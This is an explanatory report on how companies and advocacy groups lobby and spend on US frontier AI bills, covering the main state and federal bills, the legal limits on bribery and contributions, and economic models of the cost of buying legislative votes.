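# Lobbying and vote-buying on frontier AI legislation: how votes are sought, what they cost and what disclosure changes

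## The bills, the groups that fight over them, and what counts as buying a vote

Companies, investors, trade groups and advocacy groups try to win or block votes on frontier AI legislation, the laws for the most capable AI systems, through lobbying and vote-buying. In the United States, legislators in Congress and the states are deciding what developers of these systems must do to guard against disasters, and whether a federal law should override state laws on the same matter, known as preemption.

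Interested parties try to reach legislators by hiring lobbyists, supplying research and draft text, giving to campaigns, and paying for advertising through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June 2026, according to a count by the nonprofit OpenSecrets cited in KNAU's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Economists use the term "vote buyer" for anyone who offers a legislator something of value for a vote, whether or not the offer is lawful.

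### What makes a bill a frontier AI bill

A frontier AI bill places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, or limits such duties. These bills usually identify those developers by computing power, money, or both. Under the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, a model counts as "frontier" once its developer has used more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Heavier duties apply to developers with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. The heaviest begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Utah's HB 286 had the same computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

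The thresholds also affect who has a reason to spend money on influencing the legislation. A few companies would pay for compliance, while everyone else would be affected indirectly or would worry that a later legislature might lower the thresholds.

The bills impose similar duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, sets up a channel for reporting safety incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). New York's RAISE Act also requires incident reports and published safeguards. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

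The bills differ on outside auditing. Illinois's SB 315 largely copies SB 53 but makes large developers hire a third party every year to check their compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit. In addition, it would require the very largest developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge continually whether their precautions are good enough, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

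Two California laws of 2026 fit the definition only loosely. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. These two laws belong with the others because many of the same groups fought over them, and because a later bill could make the audits compulsory once qualified auditors exist.

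By 1 July the Illinois legislature had sent SB 315 to Governor Pritzker, who had signalled that he would sign it. An Illinois bill becomes law without a signature if the governor does not return it within 60 days, so only a veto could have stopped it. Anyone relying on the bill should check the state's record for his final action. The FRONTIER Act was still awaiting committee action in September, according to LegiScan's copy of the bill record, *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November without new bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

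| Bill | Main content | Status on 4 December 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Safety protocols, shutdown capability and audits for the costliest models | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Governor's veto message |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Law; signed 29 September 2025 | Office of Governor Gavin Newsom |
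| California SB 813 | Voluntary scheme for designating independent verification organisations | Law; signed 9 September 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | GovBuddy; Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney |
| California AB 1405 | State registry of AI auditors | Law; signed 9 September 2026 | CIO Dive |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports and published safeguards | Law; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Mondaq |
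| Illinois SB 315 | SB 53's core duties plus a yearly outside audit | Passed both houses; with the governor at last confirmed report (1 July) | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| Utah HB 286 | Published safety and child-protection plans, incident reports | Died in the state Senate in 2026 | Broadband Breakfast |
| Federal moratorium proposal (2025) | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Removed from the budget bill by the Senate, 99 to 1, on 1 July 2025 | Broadband Breakfast |
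| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal audits, incident reports and emergency orders; limits on state laws | In House committees at last confirmed report (9 September); revision announced | LegiScan; Broadband Breakfast |

### Who wants what

Leading the Future is a super PAC that draws most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its stated mission, as KNAU quotes it, is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI, and to oppose the people who support those policies. It has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm, to have allies whichever party governs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says that it supports policymakers who want a "smart national regulatory framework for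 AI", which could describe a federal law with strict audits or one with hardly any duties.

Public First exists to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and it backs candidates who favour stricter oversight. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, pledged $20 million to Public First's sister organisation, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). This type of US advocacy nonprofit can spend on politics and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. When it announced the gift, Anthropic described the group as opposing federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". That wording leaves room for this side, too, to accept preemption if the federal safeguards were strong enough.

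Meta has concentrated on the states. It funds the American Technology Excellence Project and a California committee, and with Google it backs another committee for California legislative races. According to KNAU, Meta's own committees aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California. Meta's position on a particular bill is a better guide than that general aim to which duties it would accept.

The trade groups represent many companies, and they commonly complain that state rules differ. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". CCIA's economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.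 Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

The industry made a more specific case on California's audit bills. CCIA, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another business group wrote in a letter on AB 1405 that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. When SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission to develop such standards, TechNet opposed the bill and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. The Chamber argued that seven people could not master every field that uses AI and that established standards bodies were better placed to do the work. That position is coherent, but it would also have left California without its own auditing standards for longer. The law as enacted has no commission.

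The laboratories' positions do not always match those of the committees that their founders, investors or staff support. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315, a state law with compulsory audits, while Leading the Future was running advertisements against Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, arguing that such laws create a "chaotic patchwork". Brockman donates his own money, so his donations are not a reliable guide to OpenAI's position.

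Anthropic has moved towards supporting heavier regulation. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, after a period of trial and error. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted regulators to block the release of models that fail mandatory tests, an approach modelled on aviation safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes both statements. Anthropic may well believe in this policy, but it may also gain from it, since a laboratory that already publishes its safety procedures has less to change, and a big company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a small one.

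Andreessen Horowitz deserves the same scrutiny. It has a stake in OpenAI, but it also invests in many young companies. Probably few of them would cross the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The risk to the rest depends on what legislators do next and on whether developers pass on their costs.

Supporters of regulation are also divided. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two safety groups, asked for amendments to SB 813 before they would back it fully. Eticas, which audits algorithms, registered in support of a bill that could bring auditors business. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects safety organisations' praise for the FRONTIER Act, but a sponsor chose the quotations, and several include reservations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

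Consumer and privacy advocates have more to lose from preemption, because they also care about state laws on children, civil rights and personal data. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft behind the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The sponsors then narrowed the preemption clause, and Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, came to support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Trahan's November revision would go further and adopt "floor preemption", which lets stricter state laws stand. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in any case.

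State legislators want to keep the power to regulate AI. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the House draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, which failed after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". He plans to bring the bill back. Yet he told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division would leave to Congress much of what frontier AI bills cover.

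### Four things that "buying a vote" can mean

The phrase can refer to a bribe, a campaign contribution, independent election spending or lobbying. American law treats these very differently.

The federal bribery statute, 18 U.S.C. § 201, makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise anything of value to a federal official, including a member of Congress, with intent to influence an official act. It also forbids the official to corruptly seek or accept anything of value in return for being influenced. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California* (1999), the Supreme Court said that bribery requires a quid pro quo, meaning a specific intent to exchange something of value for an official act. A vote on a bill is an official act, but the Court held in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) that arranging a meeting is not one by itself. That ruling overturned the conviction of a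 former Virginia governor who had taken gifts and loans from a businessman.

Section 201 does not cover state legislators, so prosecutors charge them under state law, such as sections 85 and 86 of California's Penal Code, or under other federal statutes. One of these, section 666 of Title 18, covers bribes to officials of state and local bodies that receive federal money. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the section does not cover a reward an official receives after the act without having agreed to it beforehand.

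A campaign contribution is lawful within limits, even from a donor with business before the legislature. Federal law caps what a person may give to a federal candidate and bars companies from using their own funds to give to one; the states set their own rules. The Supreme Court upheld the federal caps in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) as a guard against corruption. Because candidates need money to campaign, courts ask for clear proof before they treat a contribution as a corrupt payment. *McCormick v. United States* (1991) concerned a West Virginia legislator who took money from doctors seeking a change in licensing law. The Court held that an official who takes a contribution commits extortion only if he takes it in return for an explicit promise to act. In *Evans v. United States* (1992), it held that the crime is complete once the official accepts a payment knowing that it is in return for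 official acts, whether or not he performs them. Justice Kennedy added in a concurrence that the parties need not state the bargain expressly.

Independent spending pays for advertisements or canvassing without the candidate's cooperation. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ended the federal ban on such spending by corporations, reasoning that spending without coordination does not corrupt. That year, a federal appeals court in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* struck down the caps on donations to groups that only spend independently, which led to super PACs. If the spender coordinates with the candidate, the law treats the money as a contribution.

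Politicians who trade official acts for money can be convicted even if the money goes through an outside group. Between 2017 and early 2020, the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates put about $60 million into a scheme centred on a 501(c)(4) nonprofit controlled by Larry Householder, a Republican legislator in Ohio. As speaker of the Ohio House, he pushed through a law in July 2019 to rescue two nuclear plants. Much of the money came after that, mainly to defeat a referendum against the law. A jury convicted him in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

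Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials through meetings, testimony, letters and draft text. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the main federal statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires lobbyists to register and report. Much of the research, drafting and political information they provide goes to legislators who already agree with them. Political scientists call this help a legislative subsidy, which lets allies do more and need not change anyone's mind.

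The economic models of vote-buying cover all four, and applying them to a company or a safety group does not imply that anyone has committed a crime. The models require only a legislator with a preference and an outsider with something to offer. Suppose that a senator mildly favours an audit bill and would vote against it only in return for campaign help worth at least $200,000 to her. That minimum is her reservation price. An opponent's willingness to pay is the most it would spend to defeat the bill. The senator's vote is pivotal if it changes whether the bill passes. A vote buyer may still want a supermajority, meaning more votes than a simple majority, because a rival can try to win legislators back. The buy-back price is what the rival must pay to win back one of them.

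Models of vote-buying often assume that both sides keep their bargain. That assumption fits poorly with the law, because an explicit promise of a vote in return for a contribution is what a prosecutor would look for. A lawful vote buyer therefore has to rely on reputation and repeated dealings, and a legislator has to guess whether the help or the attack advertisements will come.

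## Counting the votes a bill needs and finding where it can be stopped

A lawful vote buyer cannot hold a legislator to a promise, so it has good reason to depend on as few legislators as possible. It can work out which ones matter by listing, in order, every point a bill must pass: committee, floor, the same steps in the second chamber, and the president or governor. For each point, the list should include the number of votes the bill needs and the smallest number of people who could stop it.

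If a chamber has *n* members and a bill needs *q* of their votes, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can stop it by withholding theirs. The US Senate has 100 members and normally needs 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can keep a bill from reaching a final vote. At some points one person can stop a bill, because a committee chair or a chamber's leader decides whether a vote happens.

### The stopping points in Congress and in California

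| Point | Votes to get past it | Fewest people who can stop the bill there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress: committee in either chamber | Majority of those voting | 1 (the chair, by not scheduling it) |
| House floor | 218 of 435 | 1 (the Speaker, by not scheduling it); 218 in a vote |
| Senate, ending debate | 60 of 100 | 41 |
| Senate, final vote | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 50, if the vice president does not side with the bill |
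| President | Signature | 1 |
| Overriding the president's veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| California: committee in either chamber | Majority of the committee's members | 4 in a committee of seven |
| Assembly floor | 41 of 80 | 40 |
| State Senate floor | 21 of 40 | 20 |
| Governor | Signature, or no action | 1 |
| Overriding the governor's veto | 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate | 27 Assembly members or 14 senators |

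The figures for Congress assume that everyone votes. The House passes a bill by a majority of those voting, so absences can bring the number needed below 218. California requires a majority of the whole membership, so a member who doesn't vote hurts a bill as much as one who votes no. The same is true when the US Senate votes to end debate, because the 60 votes required are three fifths of all sitting senators. In these cases, a bill's opponent can settle for persuading a legislator to be absent, which is easier to explain to constituents than a no vote.

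Supporters can sometimes get round a single blocker. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, though members of the majority party seldom defy their leaders this way. If the FRONTIER Act moved quickly in December, it could also be lost to adjournment. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, and if Congress adjourns in that time, an unsigned bill dies with no veto to override.

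The president's position is strong even without that option. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers 2019) models lawmaking as a game with 537 players: the members of both chambers, the president and the vice president. A player is "critical" to a winning coalition, in the sense of casting a pivotal vote, if the coalition would lose without them. The smallest winning coalitions contain either 218 representatives, 51 votes in the Senate and the president, or 290 representatives and 67 senators without the president. Powers proves that the president ranks above every other player on any standard index of voting power, and that a senator ranks above a representative.

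The model leaves out committees, the Speaker and the Senate's 60-vote rule. With that rule added, supporters need 72 more representatives but only seven more senators if the president opposes the bill, so most of the extra work is in the House.

A bill fails if its opponents win at any one of the points where it can be stopped. If it has an 80% chance of getting through each of six points, and the chances are independent, it has about a 26% chance of becoming law. Real chances are linked, since a bill that is popular in one chamber is often popular in the next, so 26% is probably too low. Even so, having several such points favours those who want to keep the law as it is.

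After the November 2026 elections, Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." In the same statement, carried by NDTV Profit, he urged anyone serious about regulation to build a broad coalition. He is right about ordinary federal bills. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, which supporters of the 2025 moratorium tried to use. A Senate majority could also change the 60-vote rule, as it did for nominations in 2013 and 2017.

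The rule also applies to Hunt's side. A preemption law would ordinarily need 60 votes, so defenders of state regulation need only 41 senators to block one. State laws stay in force until such a law passes.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 passed every stage at which the California legislature could have stopped it, but the governor vetoed it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the final version would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and let the state's attorney general sue. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

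The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action campaigned for California's SB 1047 and responded to its veto in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

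OpenAI opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), as did Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce. Meta wrote to lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). Anthropic asked for changes in July, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the benefits of the amended bill likely outweighed its costs.

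Despite the opposition, no senator voted against SB 1047 in the early committee votes. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists a 9–0 vote in the Senate Judiciary Committee and an 11–0 vote in Governmental Organization. The seven members of the Appropriations Committee then voted unanimously to put the bill on their "suspense file", a list of costly bills that the committee decides together at a later hearing. Four of those seven senators could have stopped the bill at that hearing. The committee stopped SB 903, a bill on PFAS chemicals, this way on 16 May, the day set for SB 1047's hearing. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) lists SB 903 as "Held in committee and under submission."

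The full Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It also describes large amendments Wiener made on 15 August in response to advice from industry. He removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave the governing role to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, with members chosen by the governor and the legislature.

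The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Seven of the 16 no votes came from Democrats, and two Republicans voted for the bill. Thirteen members who had answered the roll call that morning did not vote on it. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day, and the bill went to Newsom.

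To defeat the bill on the Assembly floor, opponents would have needed eight of those 48 supporters to withhold their votes. Once it reached the governor, they needed only his veto. He vetoed it on 29 September, which raised the number of Assembly votes supporters needed to 54, six more than they had won. California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years, and it did not try this time.

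In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. It selected them by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

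The opponents had won a weaker bill from the legislature, and Newsom then vetoed it. It is harder to show that their lobbying caused the veto. Gluck noted that the veto came amid strong resistance from Silicon Valley, and CalChamber (2024) thanked the governor for it the same day, but both things would also have happened if Newsom had disliked the bill from the start. His veto message does not mention lobbying, but few governors would credit a lobbyist in such a message, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

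Newsom's arguments overlap only partly with the opponents'. The Chamber said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's place as a global hub at risk. Newsom also warned of curtailing innovation, and he began his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. Meta had complained in its letter of "regulatory fragmentation", but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". A law that met his main objection would cover more developers, including some of the small ones that Meta said it was worried about.

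A record of what Newsom thought before the companies approached him, and of who met him in September, would be much better evidence of whether lobbying influenced his veto. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has no audit or shutdown requirement, but that doesn't settle the question. He may have preferred a lighter law all along, or he may have learned what the industry would tolerate. Lobbying is more clearly connected to the August amendments than to the veto, because Wiener changed the text after hearing from the companies.

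### Utah's HB 286

HB 286 failed much earlier in the process, before either chamber voted on it. The bill, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, went first to the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee, which recommended it on 27 January 2026 by eight votes to none, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

The bill reached the House floor on 5 February, and the House "circled" it the same day (FastDemocracy, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). Circling postpones a bill but keeps its place on the calendar. Sponsors sometimes ask for it, so it isn't necessarily hostile.

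A week later, on 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and proposes no amendment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the memo public three days later.

On 27 February HB 286 was still waiting for a House vote, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March, according to the advocacy group Better Utah's bill tracker, and three days later it went into the file of bills not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026). These records show that the bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the state Senate. Anyone who relied on that report to work out who stopped the bill would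 look to the wrong chamber's leaders.

Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the White House memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). The House had postponed the bill a week before the memo, which complicates her account, but the pressure may have started earlier. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over a few weeks, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no change would make it acceptable.

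Two other facts support the view that the White House was decisive. The Utah House passed a bill on companion chatbots while HB 286 was still on the calendar, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026), so legislators had not turned against AI regulation in general. Governor Spencer Cox was not an obvious obstacle either, since he had said that regulation "should be left to the states". The evidence linking pressure to outcome is stronger than in California because it includes a written demand and direct contact with the sponsor. An account from the House leaders who controlled the calendar would strengthen it further.

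This pressure came from the White House, which can neither vote on nor veto bills in Utah's legislature. Its influence was over Republican legislators who had reasons to stay on good terms with a Republican president. A company may have asked the White House to step in, but the memo is not evidence of that, and an analyst should not count the pressure as corporate lobbying without other evidence.

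Fiefia went on to beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary on 23 June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reported. Many things affect a primary, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of HB 286, but it does suggest that a Republican in Utah could defy the White House on AI and keep his party's voters. Fiefia will now sit in the state Senate, whose majority leader received the memo.

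### What a count of floor votes misses

Judging a campaign by its floor votes is a common mistake, because those votes are the easiest to find. SB 1047 passed the Assembly with 48 votes before the governor vetoed it, and HB 286 failed on Utah's House calendar without reaching a floor vote. A study that matched campaign contributions to roll calls would therefore count SB 1047 as a heavy defeat for the companies that opposed it and omit HB 286.

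Floor votes can also be a poor guide to what legislators want. A member who expects a veto can vote for a bill to please its supporters, with little risk that it becomes law. A member who privately opposes the bill can skip the vote. The 13 Assembly members who cast no vote on SB 1047 may have had various reasons, including other business.

A bill can have enough votes to pass one chamber and still be stopped by the leader of the other, as happened in Florida. The state Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" in early March 2026 with Governor Ron DeSantis's backing. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, then told reporters that he would not bring it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios.

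A researcher can avoid this mistake by starting with the last action in the bill's history and asking who controlled the next step. In Utah, that means examining the House leaders who set the calendar and the officials who contacted Fiefia before turning to the campaign accounts of the 75 House members. The number of people who control that step also affects what a vote buyer would have to pay, since the price of one speaker's cooperation can be very different from the price of a majority.

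## Estimating the price of a majority when no rival is bidding

When a vote buyer faces no opposing spending, the price of a majority is the total price of the cheapest additional votes it needs. Each vote's price is the legislator's reservation price, the least she would accept for voting against her own preference, which may mean setting aside a conviction or annoying voters. A lawful buyer offers campaign help or support for her other bills, so any dollar figure is an estimate of what that help is worth to her.

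Suppose seven legislators must decide on an audit bill that needs four votes to pass. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A legislator with a positive leaning would vote for the bill anyway. A negative leaning measures how much she would lose by voting yes, in arbitrary units.

| Legislator | Leaning | Reservation price for a yes vote | Cost of this vote and all cheaper ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
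| A | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| E | −4 | 4 | 7 |
| F | −6 | 6 | 13 |
| G | −9 | 9 | 22 |

A and B vote yes without being paid. The buyer needs two more votes, and the cheapest are C and D, so the majority costs 3. If the rules required five votes, the price would rise to 7.

The buyer's own gain affects whether it buys the majority, but not the price. A company that stood to gain 1,000 units from the bill would pay 3, the same as one that stood to gain 10. A company that stood to gain only 2 units would not buy, because the price exceeds its gain.

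An analyst has to estimate reservation prices from past votes, public statements and the make-up of each legislator's district. A mistake about one legislator may matter less than it seems, because the buyer can buy another legislator's vote instead. If D wanted 10 units, the buyer would buy E's vote and the majority would cost 5.

### Why the mildly opposed receive the most

Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, worked out this logic for a whole legislature. He placed legislators along a line by the policy each prefers. For AI bills, the line might run from no duties on developers to very strict ones. Each legislator prefers the bill or the current law, whichever is closer to her own position, and a payment can compensate her for voting for the other.

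A buyer that can offer each legislator a different amount pays the most to those who are slightly opposed. Firm supporters need no payment, and the buyer can reach a majority without the firm opponents, who cost too much. In the example, D receives the largest payment and G receives nothing. A company that gives heavily to A is probably doing something other than buying a vote, such as helping an ally win re-election.

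Reading notes on the paper, *Snyder (1991)* (2016), give the payment formula. Call the current law *s*, the bill *x* and a legislator's preferred policy *z*. Her dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from *z*, multiplied by a number α for how much she or her constituents care about the issue. A legislator who prefers the current law must therefore receive

α[(*x* − *z*)² − (*s* − *z*)²].

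The buyer makes this payment only to legislators between the median and the point halfway between the bill and the current law. Legislators on the bill's side of the halfway point already favour the bill, and the buyer doesn't need the votes of those on the far side of the median to reach a majority.

If legislators are spread evenly along the line and the current law sits at the median, the total payment is proportional to the cube of the distance between the bill and the current law. A bill that goes twice as far costs eight times as much, because the buyer must win over twice as many legislators and pay each four times as much on average. A buyer that can write the bill therefore asks for less than it wants. The same arithmetic applies to sponsors. If Scott Wiener's amendments to SB 1047 brought the bill closer to what wavering members wanted, they also lowered the price of those members'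 votes.

Every payment rises in proportion to α, so a bill becomes more expensive when constituents start to care about it, which also explains why some buyers avoid attention. Snyder found that lobbyists with extreme positions generally prefer an issue to stay obscure, while those close to the median legislator prefer it to be prominent.

All this assumes the buyer knows where each legislator stands. A buyer who had to make everyone the same offer would need to promise 2 units for each yes vote in the example. A, B, C and D would all accept, and the majority would cost 8 units instead of 3.

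### Paying only for decisive votes

In Snyder's model, the buyer pays for each vote whether or not it changes the result. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that a buyer who can reward decisive votes differently may win for almost nothing. The argument applies to legislators who care whether the bill passes but not how they themselves vote.

The working paper, Dal Bó (2004), *Bribing Voters*, explains the method with a property developer who wants to buy a green area that three neighbours own together. Two yes votes approve the sale, which all three oppose. Say that each would lose $10,000 from it. The developer promises every neighbour one cent for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour then considers what the other two might do:

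- If both vote no, the sale fails whatever she does, so she may as well vote yes and take the cent.
- If both vote yes, the sale goes through whatever she does, and again a yes vote earns her a cent.
- If they split, her yes vote approves the sale and costs her $10,000, but the developer pays her $10,000.01.

Voting yes leaves each neighbour a cent better off in every case, so all three vote yes and no single vote is decisive. The developer pays three cents, and the neighbours lose $30,000 between them. A single owner facing the same $10,000 loss would have held out for that amount, so the group is cheaper to buy than one person. The method works for a group of any size, under any voting rule short of unanimity.

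Now suppose that the leanings in the seven-legislator example measured what each legislator loses if the bill passes, regardless of how she votes. The buyer could offer C, D and E a token sum for a yes vote and promise them 1, 2 and 4 units if their votes proved decisive. The bill would pass by five votes to two, and the buyer would owe only the token sums. The buyer would still need money in reserve, because if B unexpectedly voted no, the bill would pass by four to three, every yes vote would be decisive, and the buyer would owe 7 units.

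Legislators' doubts about whether the buyer will pay are the most serious of several things that can defeat the scheme in lawful politics. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer keeps its promises, perhaps because a long-lived company wants a reputation for doing so. But when the scheme works, the large payments never fall due, so legislators never see the buyer make one. Stating the offer explicitly would also invite a bribery charge.

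The buyer must also be able to see how everyone voted and make each person's payment depend on the full tally. With secret ballots, or with a plain offer of money for a yes vote, the developer would have to compensate two neighbours in full, which would cost about $20,000. In legislatures that publish roll calls, a buyer can see how everyone voted.

Publishing votes also has an opposite effect, because constituents can punish a legislator for her own vote even when it didn't change the result. If such punishment cost each neighbour $1,000 for voting yes, the developer would have to pay about $3,000. The promise about decisive votes means the developer needn't pay for the harm done by the sale, but he must still pay for the harm each neighbour suffers by voting yes. The leanings in the table are costs of casting a yes vote, so the price is still 3.

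Legislators cannot protect themselves merely by agreeing to vote no, since each would still do better by breaking the agreement. They need a way to enforce it, such as a disciplined party. They can also raise the number of votes required. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the buyer must compensate every legislator. Dal Bó suggests that Congress does something similar when it sends a bill through an extra committee.

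Votes can be cheap even when a lobbyist offers nothing extra for decisive ones. In Ramseyer and Rasmusen's model of bribery, legislators accept bribes worth less than what they lose by taking them, so they may prefer to suppress bribery altogether. A legislator who expects a bill to pass anyway has little reason to hold out for a high price, so lobbyists have a reason to make the bill look inevitable. But small offers may fail if legislators expect one another to refuse.

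### Buying votes without knowing the legislators' preferences

A vote buyer often does not know how strongly each legislator opposes a bill, and the legislators may not know this about one another. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) study such a buyer, who knows only the range of losses a member might suffer from the bill and how likely each is. The buyer makes its offers publicly, pays each member for her own yes vote whatever the tally, and wants to be certain of winning. They assume that members will vote in whichever pattern is worst for the buyer, so the buyer cannot rely on everyone expecting the bill to pass.

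In the simplest case, three members all oppose a proposal that needs two votes to pass. Each member privately knows what she would lose if it passed, and that loss is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the buyer pays only two members, each of them knows that the proposal needs her vote. Either might have a loss close to 1, so the buyer must offer each 1, for a total of 2.

Paying all three is cheaper because each member now weights her loss by the chance that her vote will be decisive. Suppose the other two accept whenever their losses are below 2/3. The chance that exactly one of them votes yes is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. A member whose own loss is 2/3 then has an expected loss from voting yes of 2/3 × 4/9, or 8/27. No other cutoff gives a higher figure, so an offer slightly above 8/27 is enough to get every member to accept. Three such offers cost about 8/9 in total, less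 than half the price of buying two members.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that when members vote simultaneously and a proposal needs *m* votes, the buyer's cheapest plan is to pay at least 3*m*/2 − 1 members, or all of them if there are fewer than that. For large *m*, the buyer pays at least about 50% more members than it needs.

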